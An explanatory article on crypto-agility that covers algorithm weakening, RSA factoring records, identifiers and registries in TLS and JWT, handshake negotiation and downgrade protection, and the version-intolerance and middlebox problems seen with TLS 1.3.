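# Crypto-agility: building systems so that broken algorithms can be replaced

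## What is crypto-agility, and why must algorithms be replaced?

Cryptographic agility, or crypto-agility, is the ability to replace the cryptographic algorithms in a computer system while keeping it secure and running. These algorithms are the basic building blocks of cryptography, such as methods for scrambling or signing messages. Some become weak over decades as computers get faster, and others fail soon after someone discovers how to attack them. Systems often outlast the algorithms they use. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that designers of most early applications expected the first algorithm they chose to last for the system's whole life. NIST writes the cryptographic standards for US federal agencies and has had to withdraw several of them.

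### The cryptography in one web connection

When a customer opens her bank's website, anyone along the route between her browser and the bank's server may be able to read or alter the data they exchange. The two machines therefore have to complete several tasks before the login page appears, each using its own kind of algorithm. A protocol is the set of agreed rules for such an exchange, including how the algorithms fit into it. On the web, the protocol is Transport Layer Security (TLS).

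A cipher encrypts most of the data. It uses a key, a secret string of bits, to turn readable data into ciphertext and back. The usual cipher today is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It needs the same secret key at both ends, as Eisele (2026) points out for encrypted files in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, but the browser and the server have no secure channel for sending one. A key-exchange method solves this problem. Each machine keeps one value private and sends the other a public value derived from it, then combines its own private value with the public value it has received. Both machines get the same secret, which an eavesdropper who has only the two public values cannot feasibly work out.

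The browser still has no evidence of whose server is at the other end. The bank therefore has a key pair, made up of a private key that it keeps to itself and a public key that anyone may have. The server uses the private key to put a digital signature on the exchange, and the browser checks the signature with the public key. The public key arrives in a certificate, a file that links it to the website's name. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for such links, has signed the certificate, and the browser comes with a list of the authorities it trusts.

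Signatures also depend on hash functions, which reduce data of any length to a short digest of fixed length. It should be infeasible to find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same digest. Because the signer signs the digest rather than the whole document, a forger who can make collisions can obtain a signature on a harmless document and attach it to a harmful one.

Scientific American traces RSA to Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman in 1977. It is the signature algorithm whose ageing is easiest to follow, because its security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number. The owner of a key pair picks two large primes, p and q, and publishes their product n, the modulus, together with a number e. The private key is a number d chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). To sign a digest h, the owner raises h to the power d and keeps the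 remainder on division by n. To check the signature, anyone can raise it to the power e, divide by n, and compare the remainder with h. If p = 61 and q = 53, then n is 3233, and e = 17 gives d = 2753. Anyone who can factor 3233 into 61 and 53 can calculate d and sign as the owner. Real systems first pad the digest and use primes hundreds of digits long.

In *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, McPherrin (2026) describes using a desktop computer to factor a 512-bit RSA key belonging to E-Certify, a long-defunct Canadian certificate authority. He found the key by searching the certificates that came with old browsers. Netscape 4.51, from March 1999, trusted it, so anyone who had the private key in 1999 could have signed a certificate for any website, including a bank's, and that version of Netscape would have accepted it. Netscape dropped the key in 2002.

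### How an algorithm stops being adequate

An algorithm has k bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2^k steps. For a good cipher, the best attack is to try every key, so its security in bits equals the length of its key. A key of a given length protects less as computers get faster. This happened to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the first published encryption standard in 1977. Its 56-bit key has about 7 × 10^16 possible values, and a thousand machines that each test a billion keys a second can try them all in about 20 hours. The same machines would need about 10^19 years for a 128-bit key.

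By the late 1990s, a practical search of this kind threatened DES. Barker and colleagues report that Triple DES, which performs DES operations with two or three separate keys, was introduced in 1999 as a temporary measure until a stronger algorithm was ready. That algorithm, AES, uses keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits and became a standard in 2001. NIST did not disallow Triple DES until 2024, 25 years after its introduction.

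An algorithm can also weaken without any improvement in computers, because someone finds a better attack than the designers knew of. The hash function SHA-1 produces a 160-bit digest, and its users counted on 80 bits of strength against collisions, meaning that finding one would take about 2^80 attempts. The exponent is half the digest length because a collision can be between any two of the inputs tried. In 2005 researchers showed that fewer attempts were enough, and practical collisions came later.

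A sound algorithm can have a flawed implementation. For example, if the time a server takes to sign a message depends on the bits of its private key, an attacker who measures that time may be able to recover the key, however long it is. The implementation then has to be replaced, but the algorithm can stay. Barker and colleagues count this as a transition too, and it is one reason a system needs to be able to replace cryptographic code quickly even when nobody doubts the algorithm.

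The last way is a change of rules, which they call "regulatory obsolescence". The bank must replace an algorithm that its regulator no longer accepts, even if no one has broken it. For example, RSA with a 2048-bit modulus has about 112 bits of strength, and no one is close to factoring a modulus of that size. Yet Rameshan and Messmer (2026) note in *An Assessment Framework for Application-Level Cryptographic Agility* that NIST has announced that it will deprecate public-key algorithms of that strength by 2030 and disallow them by 2035, as part of the move to algorithms that resist quantum computers. Rules also differ between countries, so a product that meets the US standards may need other algorithms for Russia.

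### Slow weakening and sudden failure

These causes differ in how much warning they give, and RSA is the best-documented case of slow weakening. Its strength depends on the size of its modulus, so users can respond to better factoring methods by using longer keys. When NIST approved RSA for signatures in 2000, it set a minimum modulus of 1024 bits, to provide at least 80 bits of strength. In 2013 it raised the minimum to 2048 bits, to provide at least 112 bits. The extra 32 bits of strength multiply the attacker's work by about four billion.

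Anyone can follow attackers' progress, because in 1991 the company that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had founded published a list of moduli and offered cash prizes for factoring them. Researchers factored the first 512-bit modulus in 1999 and a 768-bit one in December 2009. From 2020 to 2026 the record was RSA-250, which has 250 digits, or 829 bits. According to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), factoring it took roughly 2,700 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years, spread over tens of thousands of machines.

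On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu set a record by announcing the factors of an 862-bit number. *New RSA number factored* estimates that this number has the strength of a 74-bit cipher key. On 19 September Stephen Weis broke the record by factoring an 896-bit number with Claude, the AI model made by his employer Anthropic, and published the two primes (Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*). According to Eisele, Claude's part was to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

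How far is that from 1024 bits? The work of the number field sieve, the best known method for factoring such numbers on ordinary computers, grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a 1024-bit modulus takes about 30 times the work of an 896-bit one, which would be around 900 GPU-years. This estimate is crude because it ignores memory and differences in software, but it suggests that an organisation with several thousand GPUs could do the job. The work required may already be less. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that AI agents working with cryptographers had reduced the resources needed to forge 1024-bit signatures and had found a less demanding way to factor the keys. Keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure against these attacks, and *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After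 RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) also puts 2048-bit RSA out of reach of any non-quantum computer for now.

Experts did not predict this timetable very well. Schneier on Security's *768-bit Number Factored* (2010) quotes the team behind the 2009 record, who thought it reasonable to expect an academic group to factor a 1024-bit modulus within the next decade. None did, and in September 2026 McPherrin still knew of no such factorisation, though he thought a government could manage one. The team's advice to phase out 1024-bit keys within three to four years has held up much better. NIST raised its minimum in 2013, and web certificates stopped using 1024-bit keys more than a decade ago. An organisation that replaces a key some years too early spends money sooner than it had to, but one that waits too long loses whatever the key protected, including any old encrypted traffic that someone has saved. It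 is therefore sensible to replace an algorithm well before it is expected to break, and slow weakening makes it possible to set a date for doing so.

Sudden failure allows no such planning. A programming error that exposes private keys is harmless in practice until someone finds it, and from then on every affected key is suspect. A mathematical discovery can just as suddenly cast doubt on an algorithm that had a comfortable security margin, and longer keys may not help. But some surprises still leave time to act. The 2005 result on SHA-1 left years, and so far the same seems true of the cryptographic discoveries of late 2026, including the theoretical attacks on post-quantum algorithms that Ferreira (2026) describes in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*. The bank needs to be able to replace an algorithm within the time it has to act. It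 has little influence over how long that is, but a good deal over how long the replacement takes.

### What counts as agility

NIST's December 2025 definition concerns that second period. In a white paper, Barker and colleagues define crypto-agility as whatever is needed to replace or adapt algorithms in anything from protocols and applications to firmware and hardware "while preserving security and ongoing operations". NIST replaced the paper with an updated edition on 29 June 2026, but the new abstract defines the term in exactly the same words.

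They add that the meaning depends on the setting, and describe three. In a computing system, such as the bank's web server, agility is the ability to adopt new algorithms and stop using vulnerable ones without disrupting the running system. This may take new software libraries, changes to the interfaces through which programs call them, or new hardware. In a protocol such as TLS, it is the ability to add new algorithms and exclude vulnerable ones while browsers and servers from different makers can still communicate. In an enterprise, meaning the bank as a whole, it is the ability to move everything off a vulnerable algorithm quickly, with little disruption and no major rebuilding.

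Making one part of a system crypto-agile does not make the other parts agile. Rameshan and Messmer of IBM Research observe that a protocol may handle new algorithms well without helping an application whose source code names RSA wherever it signs something. A bank could have an up-to-date TLS server in front of a payments program that only a team of programmers can change. Rameshan and Messmer argue that "crypto-agility" now refers to several independent abilities (replacing an algorithm, selecting one by policy, substituting one implementation for another), and that people who treat them as one build systems that are agile in one respect and rigid in the others.

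*Toward a Common Understanding of Cryptographic Agility* (Näther, Herzinger and colleagues, 2024) screened 84 sources and analysed the 48 that offered their own definition of the term, half of them peer-reviewed. All 48 named something that agility lets people do, and 46 named the things it applies to, but there was no consensus beyond that. Some treated agility as a property of a system, others as an engineering practice or a goal. Näther and colleagues therefore define it broadly, as an approach, objective or property that provides for setting up, identifying and modifying encryption methods and keys, flexibly and efficiently, while business continues. They shorten this to "the changeability of cryptographic entities", where an entity can be anything from a key to a whole software library. Changeability consists of adding, removing, enabling and disabling entities, and replacing one combines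 removal and addition.

The short version is useful for distinguishing agility from related concepts. It deliberately leaves out speed, cost and continuity, on the grounds that these describe how well a system changes and not whether it can. That seems too much to leave out for the sake of simplicity. Users of Triple DES did change to AES over 23 years, so their systems were changeable in some sense, but few people would call them agile. Näther and colleagues accept that changeability in any actual case should be judged by cost, effort, risk and continuity. NIST's wording includes at least part of this, since a bank that can change its algorithms only by closing for a month does not meet it.

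The four operations do help with extensibility, which engineers easily mistake for agility. A protocol is extensible if its designers can add a feature, such as a new algorithm, without updating every implementation at once. But adding a new algorithm doesn't remove the old one, and an attacker may be able to exploit a broken algorithm as long as the bank's server still accepts it. A 2016 NIST presentation, which Barker and colleagues reproduce, listed both adding new algorithms and gracefully retiring vulnerable or obsolete cryptography as parts of agility. For a similar reason, Näther and colleagues distinguish agility from interoperability, the ability to communicate securely with many partners using several algorithms at the same time. A server that supports many algorithms can communicate with almost any browser, but that doesn't show how hard it would be to remove one of them.

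Finally, a migration is a one-time change, such as the move from Triple DES to AES, whereas agility is a lasting property that makes each migration cheaper. An organisation can complete a migration without gaining any agility, for example by replacing every device that has a fixed 1024-bit RSA key with one that has a fixed 2048-bit key. When the minimum key size rises again, it has to buy new devices again. Barker and colleagues consider it generally cheaper to design a long-lived device for such changes from the start.

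## How does a message say which algorithm protects it?

The output of a good cipher looks like random bytes, so the bank's server cannot tell from the data alone whether the browser used AES or some other cipher. If everyone always used the same algorithm, programmers could build it into the software at both ends and messages would not need to mention it. Once there is a second algorithm, the two ends need an algorithm identifier, a label that names the one in use. Housley (2015), in *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms*, calls such a label "a minimal step" towards agility. His guidelines are official advice from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standards for TLS and many other internet protocols.

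### Three places for the name

A protocol can carry the algorithm's identifier in the message, store it in a record beside the key, or let the protocol version imply it.

Early in each TLS connection, the server sends the browser a two-byte code that identifies a cipher suite, a set of algorithms used together. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, assigns the hexadecimal code 13 01 to the suite TLS_AES_128_GCM_SHA256. This suite combines AES, using a 128-bit key and a mode called GCM that also detects tampering, with the hash function SHA-256. The code 13 03 stands for a suite with the same hash but a different cipher, ChaCha20-Poly1305. A server that switches between these suites changes only one byte of the code, and the message format stays the same.

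The bank's certificate is a stored record. It holds the public key and an object identifier for the key's algorithm, which is a series of numbers that traces a path through a worldwide tree of names. The identifier for an RSA key is 1.2.840.113549.1.1.1. The first three numbers lead to organisations in the United States, 113549 leads to the company that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman founded, and the rest leads to that company's entry for RSA. A second object identifier shows which algorithm the certificate authority used to sign the certificate, for example 1.2.840.113549.1.1.11 for RSA with SHA-256. Housley gives a simpler example of a stored record, a table in which each row holds a key and the identifier of its algorithm. The messages themselves then need no algorithm identifier.

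The version number is also a short code, 03 03 for TLS 1.2 and 03 04 for TLS 1.3. It can determine whatever the other identifiers don't specify, such as TLS 1.2's default function for turning the shared secret into keys. In some designs, the version determines almost everything. Paragon Initiative Enterprises' *Cipher Agility Considered Harmful* describes PASETO, a format for signed or encrypted tokens. The user picks only a version and a purpose, and the designers have fixed the algorithms for each version.

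The drawback is that a new algorithm then needs a new version of the protocol, which Barker and colleagues say usually takes a standards body significant effort. Old software may also mishandle the new version number. A TLS server that receives an unfamiliar version number is supposed to answer with the highest version it supports, but many servers refused the connection instead. TLS 1.3 browsers therefore put the code for TLS 1.2 in the old version field and list the TLS 1.3 code, 03 04, in a separate part of the message, which older servers ignore. Any identifier can fail like this if software accepts only the values in use when it was written. To prevent this, the TLS standard requires servers to skip any suite code they do not recognise and process the rest of the list.

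### One name for the set, or one for each algorithm

In TLS versions up to 1.2, a single cipher suite identifies nearly all the algorithms used. For example, TLS_DHE_RSA_WITH_AES_128_CBC_SHA256 combines a key exchange (DHE), a signature algorithm (RSA), a cipher with its key length and mode (AES_128_CBC) and a hash function (SHA256). The Internet Key Exchange protocol, IKEv2, which sets up encrypted tunnels between networks, usually gives each algorithm its own identifier.

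The number of names differs greatly. Suppose a protocol supports 4 key exchanges, 3 signature algorithms, 5 ciphers and 2 hash functions, in any combination. Then it needs

4 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 120 suite names, or 4 + 3 + 5 + 2 = 14 separate identifiers.

If every combination of algorithms has its own suite name, adding a sixth cipher creates 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 new names, one for each combination of the other algorithms. If each algorithm has a separate identifier, the sixth cipher adds only one. Both Housley and Barker's group call the growth in suite names a "combinatoric explosion".

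Using one identifier for a combination of algorithms also makes it harder to retire any one of them. In July 2026, the IETF's *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2026) forbade three old ways of exchanging keys in TLS 1.2 and discouraged a fourth. Its four lists of affected suites contain 62, 39, 69 and 52 names, 222 in all, and it amends 17 earlier standards. A handful of changes would have been enough if each key exchange had its own identifier.

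But separate identifiers do not reduce the number of combinations. The 14 identifiers still describe 120, and a sixth cipher still adds 24. With suites, the designers can examine each combination before they name it, leave the bad ones unnamed, and make sure that no suite lacks an algorithm it needs. With separate identifiers, every implementation must decide, while setting up a connection, which combinations to accept. Some combinations do not work. Others work but give less protection than they seem to, because an attacker can attack the weakest part. For example, a 256-bit cipher key gives only 80 bits of protection if the two machines agreed on it through a key exchange with 80 bits of strength. An administrator can set a local policy that excludes such combinations, but Housley observes that people who deploy these systems often have no expert to advise them.

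Housley considers both approaches good and asks only that designers use one consistently, but TLS 1.3 combines them. Each of its suites specifies only a cipher and a hash function, and the browser sends separate lists of the key exchanges and signature algorithms it supports. The server normally chooses from each list independently. In the example above, this would take 5 × 2 = 10 suites plus 4 + 3 other identifiers, or 17 in total, and a sixth cipher would add two. The TLS 1.3 standard lists only five suites because its designers also dropped every cipher they considered outdated and paired each remaining one with a single hash function.

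This arrangement seems better because it puts algorithms under one name only when they have to fit each other closely. For example, a cipher and its mode still share a name, as they nearly always have. The signature code 04 03 likewise covers a signature algorithm (ECDSA), the elliptic curve it uses and a hash function.

### What the name leaves open

Designers also have to decide whether the identifier should fix the key length. If it does, moving to longer keys requires a new identifier, which someone has to specify and everyone has to deploy. If it doesn't, an administrator can lengthen the keys without waiting for anyone, but the other side may not support the new length.

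DHE, the older form of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, does its arithmetic with remainders on division by a large prime. In TLS 1.2, the suite code doesn't specify this prime or its length. The server picks the prime after the two sides have agreed on the suite, and the browser must accept it or give up because it can't go back and try something else. Checking whether an unfamiliar prime and its accompanying values are safe takes too much computation for the browser to do on the spot. Aviram reports that some operators stayed with 1024-bit primes because that was the largest size they could count on every client to support.

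These are among the reasons the 2026 standard forbids DHE in TLS 1.2. The standard still permits DHE in TLS 1.3, where the code 01 00 names a specific set of 2048-bit parameters and 01 01 a 3072-bit set, so the two sides know what they are agreeing to. Housley wrote in 2015 that the two sides must negotiate any detail that the identifiers leave open, including key size.

### Public registries

A code is useful only if everyone gives it the same meaning, so the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps public registries of codes, including one for TLS cipher suites. Registering a new suite requires a public specification and an expert's review, but the IETF doesn't have to find that the suite is any good. The registry therefore has a "Recommended" column. "Y" means that the IETF has agreed the suite is fit for its purpose. "N" means that the IETF has not evaluated the suite, or that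 it has only limited uses.

*IANA Registry Updates for TLS and DTLS* (Salowey and Turner, 2025) added a third mark, "D", for discouraged. Before that, readers of the registry could not tell a broken suite from one that nobody had assessed, because both might have an "N". Only the IETF's standards process or its steering group can set or remove a "Y" or a "D", and a "D" must come with the reasons or a reference to them.

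IANA keeps discouraged entries in the registry. The code 00 20, for example, belongs to a suite with the weak cipher RC4. If IANA reassigned the code to a new suite, a new browser would offer 00 20 for that suite, but an old server might select it and use RC4, and the connection would fail. Similarly, a program opening an old encrypted email would look up a reassigned identifier and apply the wrong algorithm. Housley therefore advises marking an entry as deprecated once implementing it is no longer advisable, but never changing or removing it. TLS has room for this, since two bytes allow 65,536 codes.

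The mark does not disable the algorithm, so programmers still have to remove its code, and administrators have to turn it off on servers that are already running.

### Algorithms that everyone must support

Two machines that name their algorithms correctly still can't communicate if they have none in common. IETF protocols that use cryptography must therefore specify at least one strong mandatory-to-implement algorithm or suite, which every implementation has to include but nobody has to use. In TLS 1.3 the mandatory suite is 13 01, which uses AES and SHA-256. Rescorla also lists mandatory signature algorithms and one mandatory key exchange. All of these apply unless the standard for a particular application specifies otherwise.

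Mandatory algorithms also weaken over time. DES and Triple DES were both mandatory in various protocols before NIST withdrew them. Housley wants the IETF to keep the mandatory set small and to change it before the algorithms in it become weak enough to break. He recommends putting the list in a companion document, so that the IETF can revise it without reopening the protocol specification. This also lets the protocol advance towards full standard status while the list keeps changing.

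A protocol that other protocols use as a component should not have its own list of mandatory algorithms. For example, the secure email standard S/MIME uses a general format for encrypted messages. S/MIME sets the mandatory algorithms instead of the format, so other protocols that use the format can choose different ones. S/MIME also shows that an orderly change can take years. Version 3.1 introduced AES in 2004, and version 3.2 made it mandatory in 2010.

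TLS 1.3 lists its mandatory algorithms in the main standard, despite the advice to put them in a companion document. The July 2026 edition still requires a key exchange based on an elliptic curve called P-256 and recommends another called X25519. A large quantum computer could break both. The IETF can require a post-quantum method by publishing a short amendment, but implementers will then have to read both documents to find out what is mandatory.

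Implementers can prepare for such a change if they know about it in advance. IETF standards use fixed words for their requirements: MUST for an absolute requirement, SHOULD for something that an implementer may omit only for good reason, and MAY for an option. In 2005 the list of algorithms for IKEv2 introduced three variants:

- SHOULD+ means the same as SHOULD, but the algorithm will probably become a MUST.
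- SHOULD- also means the same as SHOULD, but the algorithm will probably drop to a MAY or lower.
- MUST- means the same as MUST for now, but the IETF expects to downgrade the algorithm, probably to no lower than SHOULD-.

A manufacturer that sees Triple DES listed as MUST- and AES as SHOULD+ knows that a product meant to last ten years should support AES well.

These labels help only with slow weakening. To prepare for sudden failure, Housley says a protocol should ideally have two independent sets of mandatory algorithms, so that everyone's software already includes the second set if the first is broken. The sets must differ enough that one discovery cannot break both. Some protocols require AES in two different modes to suit both small devices and fast ones, but this gives no protection against a break of AES itself. People also have to use the second set regularly, or its bugs will go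 unnoticed until it is needed. That can be a burden, because a second signature algorithm may mean a second certificate for every server.

### When the receiver trusts the label

An identifier can be a weakness if an attacker can write it. The best-known case is the JSON Web Token, a short piece of text that many websites use to keep track of who has logged in. When a customer logs in, the bank's server can give her browser a token that contains her customer number and a signature. The browser sends the token back with each request, and the server checks the signature. The token begins with a header, whose "alg" field names the signature algorithm. The designers included this field to make the format agile.

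Some software libraries used whatever algorithm the "alg" field specified. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026) describes several attacks that resulted. In the simplest, the attacker alters the contents of a token and changes "alg" to "none", a legitimate value for tokens that need no signature because something else protects them. The library then accepts the token without checking a signature.

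A subtler attack, which Tim McLean published in March 2015, exploits the difference between two ways of protecting a token, RS256 and HS256. With RS256, the bank signs the token with its private RSA key and the server checks it with the public one. HS256 uses one secret key, which both sides share. The sender combines it with the message in a hash calculation called HMAC, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. Suppose the bank uses RS256. An attacker puts another customer's number in his token and changes "alg" to HS256. He then calculates the HMAC using the bank's public RSA key, which anyone can obtain, in place of the secret key. The bank's server passes the token to the library along with the key it always uses for checking, the public RSA key. The library reads HS256, calculates the HMAC with that key, gets the same result as the attacker, and accepts the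 token as genuine.

The library is at fault because it lets an untrusted message choose how the message will be checked. The attack doesn't break RSA or HMAC. A genuine signature covers the header as well as the contents, but the library has to choose a way of checking before it has checked anything, so the signature can't protect that choice. A TLS server also names a suite in a message, but the browser has already listed the suites it will accept, and it must break off the connection if the server names any other.

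Some programmers responded by blocking the value "none". But in some applications, the code that later interpreted the field ignored capitalization, so an attacker could write "noNE" and get past the block. Sheffer and colleagues therefore want libraries to accept only algorithms on a permitted list, since nobody can foresee every bad value or odd spelling.

The main remedy is to tie each key to exactly one algorithm. The server stores that algorithm with the key in its own records. When a token arrives, the library finds the key, compares the token's "alg" value with the stored algorithm, and rejects the token if they differ. In McLean's attack, the record for the bank's public key would specify RS256, so the library would reject a token marked HS256 before doing any calculation. Sheffer and colleagues make this rule compulsory and require libraries to enforce it each time they use a key.

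The August 2026 draft is due to replace the IETF's 2020 advice. It also forbids libraries to create or accept tokens with "none" unless the calling program explicitly asks for it, and a companion draft deprecates the value altogether. For new systems, the August 2026 draft recommends identifiers that fully specify the signature algorithm, such as "Ed25519", instead of those that name a family, such as "EdDSA".

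Paragon Initiative Enterprises goes further and objects to letting a token name its own algorithm at all. It has a point, because once the server takes the algorithm from its own record, the "alg" field can only match that record or cause the server to reject the token. Sheffer and colleagues keep the field and still require applications to be able to change algorithms as old ones weaken.

Tying keys to algorithms does not hinder such changes, because a new signature algorithm generally needs a new key anyway. It can even make the old algorithm easier to remove. Barker and colleagues point out that keys expire and that their owners can revoke them. Once the bank retires its last RS256 key, its servers have no record that permits RS256, and they will reject a token that names it.

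## How do two computers agree on an algorithm?

Identifiers let two machines name any algorithm in the registry, but the machines still have to settle on one that both support. The customer's browser may be a week old and the bank's server ten years old, and neither has information about the other before they connect. To negotiate, the browser lists the algorithms it supports and the server chooses from the list. In TLS this happens during the handshake, the opening exchange of messages, which also produces the shared secret and proves the server's identity. In TLS 1.3, the browser can usually send data after one round trip, meaning one message to the server and one reply.

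### The offer, the choice and the retry

The browser's first message, the ClientHello, contains 32 random bytes, the TLS versions it supports, and separate lists of cipher suites, key exchanges and signature algorithms, each in order of preference. It also includes a key share, which is the browser's public value for the key exchange the server is likely to choose. Waiting for the server's choice before sending this value would require a second round trip.

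Suppose the browser lists three key exchanges: X25519MLKEM768, which combines X25519 with the post-quantum method ML-KEM-768, then X25519 alone, then P-256. It includes a key share for X25519 only. The server can respond in three ways:

- It accepts X25519. Its reply, the ServerHello, names the version and cipher suite it has chosen and contains its own X25519 key share. Both machines can now calculate the shared secret, and they encrypt everything that follows.
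- It wants another method from the list, say P-256. It replies with a HelloRetryRequest that names P-256. The browser checks that it did list P-256 and has not already sent a key share for it, then repeats its first message with a P-256 share in place of the old one. This adds a round trip. If the server asks for a second retry, the browser must end the connection.
- It supports none of the three, and must end the connection with an error.

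The key shares don't show which method the browser prefers. A browser may leave out the share for its preferred method because few servers support it yet. A server that takes the first share it can use may therefore choose X25519 even though both sides support the post-quantum method. Rescorla advises servers that want to follow the browser's preferences to choose from the list first and then look at the key shares, even if that means a retry.

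### How the handshake exposes tampering

The ClientHello travels unencrypted because the two machines have no shared key yet. An attacker on the network can delete the stronger entries from the browser's lists. If nothing protected the negotiation, the server would choose the best of what remained, and the browser would accept the choice because it had offered that algorithm. This is called a downgrade attack, and it would reduce every connection to the weakest algorithm that both machines still support.

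TLS 1.3 cannot stop an attacker from altering the list, but it exposes the alteration. Each machine hashes all the handshake messages exactly as it sent or received them:

transcript hash = H(message 1 ‖ message 2 ‖ … ‖ message n)

Here ‖ means joining end to end, and H is the hash function in the chosen cipher suite. After sending its certificate, the server uses its private key to sign the hash of all the handshake messages so far. The browser checks the signature against its own hash. If someone shortened the browser's list in transit, the server hashed the short list and the browser hashed the long one, so the check fails and the browser ends the connection. The transcript also covers any retry, so a forged HelloRetryRequest makes the check fail too.

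Each machine then sends a Finished message, which is an HMAC of the transcript hash under a key derived from the shared secret. This confirms that both machines have the same secret and saw the same messages. A bank's customer normally has no certificate, so her browser's Finished message is the server's only such check.

The signature protects against an attacker who steers both machines to a key exchange so weak that he can calculate the secret during the handshake. The Finished messages can't stop him, because he can use the secret to produce a correct HMAC for the altered conversation, but he still can't sign as the bank.

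In TLS 1.2, the server signs only the random values and its key-exchange data, not the browser's lists. An attacker might therefore try to push both machines back to TLS 1.2 first. To prevent this, a server that supports TLS 1.3 but answers with TLS 1.2 must end its 32 random bytes with 44 4F 57 4E 47 52 44 01, the first seven of which spell DOWNGRD. A browser that offered TLS 1.3 and finds this marker in the reply must end the connection. The attacker cannot erase the marker, because the TLS 1.2 signature covers the random values. Rescorla notes that the marker gives no protection with the old RSA key exchange, in which the server signs nothing.

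### The check needs replaceable algorithms too

The hash function and signature algorithm that protect the negotiation can themselves become weak. For example, an attacker who can find collisions in the hash function may be able to make one signature fit two versions of the conversation. Housley warned in 2015 that if a protocol allows only one algorithm to protect its negotiation, that algorithm will eventually turn out to be weak, and an attacker can then influence the choice of all the others. In TLS 1.3 both can be replaced, since the cipher suite specifies the hash function and the browser lists the signature algorithms it accepts. The standard bans the old hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 from handshake signatures.

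This makes the check circular, and a new signature algorithm does not help while the browser still accepts a broken one. Cloudflare, whose network relays traffic between visitors and websites' own servers (origin servers), now faces this problem in practice. In July 2026 it began to support the post-quantum signature algorithm ML-DSA on its connections to origin servers. Valenta and Guthrie, in *Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported*, warn that an attacker could still downgrade the connection until the side that checks the signature no longer accepts any algorithm that a quantum computer could break.

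*Automatic Key Exchange* (Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit) describes the attack. An origin server has two certificates, one with ML-DSA and one with RSA or ECDSA for older clients. An attacker with a quantum computer intercepts Cloudflare's handshake with the server, drops the post-quantum offer and answers with a forged RSA certificate. To Cloudflare, this looks like a server that has not upgraded. The transcript check does not detect the change because the attacker can sign the altered transcript with the forged certificate's key.

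Cloudflare plans to scan origin servers to find out which ones support ML-DSA, and then to refuse old-style certificates from those servers for customers who want strict protection. Browsers can't easily do the same because they connect to the whole web. One proposal is for certificate authorities to put a post-quantum signature on an old-style certificate, as proof that the server has no better certificate.

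### Servers that rejected newer versions

Negotiation also fails if software mishandles an offer that is newer than itself. Some servers, for example, refused connections when they didn't recognize the TLS version number offered. According to Böck's *TLS 1.3 and Version Intolerance*, people knew about this fault by 2003 at the latest. It does no harm until a new version appears, so the programmers who made the mistake had no way of noticing it.

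When browsers introduced TLS 1.2, too many servers were faulty for browsers to stop supporting them. Most browsers therefore retried each failed connection with TLS 1.1, then TLS 1.0, then SSL 3.0, the predecessor of TLS. The handshake's checks could not protect this sequence, because each attempt was a new handshake with no record of the earlier offers. An attacker could make the browser offer SSL 3.0 just by blocking the earlier attempts.

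According to Sullivan, in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, this did not look like a big problem while nobody knew of a severe attack on SSL 3.0. In October 2014 Bodo Möller published one, called POODLE, which lets an attacker on the network read encrypted data. Hardly any connections used SSL 3.0 by then, but the retries let an attacker force most browsers and servers to use it. The retries had also caused trouble without an attacker. Böck recalls that a bad internet connection could make a browser fall back to SSL 3.0, which gives it no way to name the website the user wants, so his correctly configured server sent the wrong certificate. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, declined to change this because it wanted to stay compatible with broken servers.

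Browsers responded to POODLE by removing SSL 3.0. Möller and Adam Langley had also proposed a marker that a browser adds to its ClientHello when it retries with an older version. A server that sees the marker and supports a newer version than the browser offered closes the connection. This works only if both sides have updated, and many servers had not. Firefox stopped retrying with older versions in 2015 and Chrome in 2016, after most operators had repaired their servers.

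Then the designers of TLS 1.3 tried the next version number, and in many scans more than 3% of servers dropped the connection. Böck's slides include some of the replies he got when he reported the fault. Citrix said it planned a fix but did not consider the fault a security issue, Cisco said it could do nothing about devices past their last day of support, and PayPal said such problems were outside its bug bounty program. The designers therefore moved the list of versions to an extension, a separate part of the message that older servers ignore, and nearly all servers then answered correctly with TLS 1.2.

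### Network devices that blocked the new handshake

Middleboxes also caused problems. Companies and mobile networks run these devices between the browser and the server to inspect or filter traffic, and many of them read the unencrypted parts of the handshake. In February 2017, Chrome and Firefox turned on a draft of TLS 1.3 for some users. Sullivan reports that Firefox's connections to Cloudflare succeeded 97.8% of the time with TLS 1.2 and 96.1% with TLS 1.3. For Chrome's connections to Gmail, the figures were 98.3% and 92.3%. Some users could not reach any website with TLS 1.3.

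Later that year, Eric Rescorla sent new measurements to the IETF's TLS mailing list. The extra failure rate with TLS 1.3 was about 1.5% in Firefox, about 3.4% in Chrome and minimal at Facebook. The browsers can't be ranked from these figures because the three companies used different methods and had different mixes of mobile, home and office users. He also reported that offering TLS 1.3 to a server that didn't support it was generally safe, and that the failures occurred when the two sides chose it. This suggests that the middleboxes mostly failed on the server's reply and later messages, which the new version-list extension did not disguise.

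The draft had removed several fields that no longer had any purpose, but some middleboxes still required them. Following an idea from Kyle Nekritz of Facebook, the IETF made the new handshake look like the old one instead of bringing back the insecure retries. The browser sends a session ID, which TLS 1.2 used to resume an earlier connection, even though there is no such connection to resume. The server sends the same ID back. Both sides also send a dummy copy of the message that used to announce the switch to encryption, and the receiver ignores it. To a middlebox, this looks like two machines resuming a TLS 1.2 connection.

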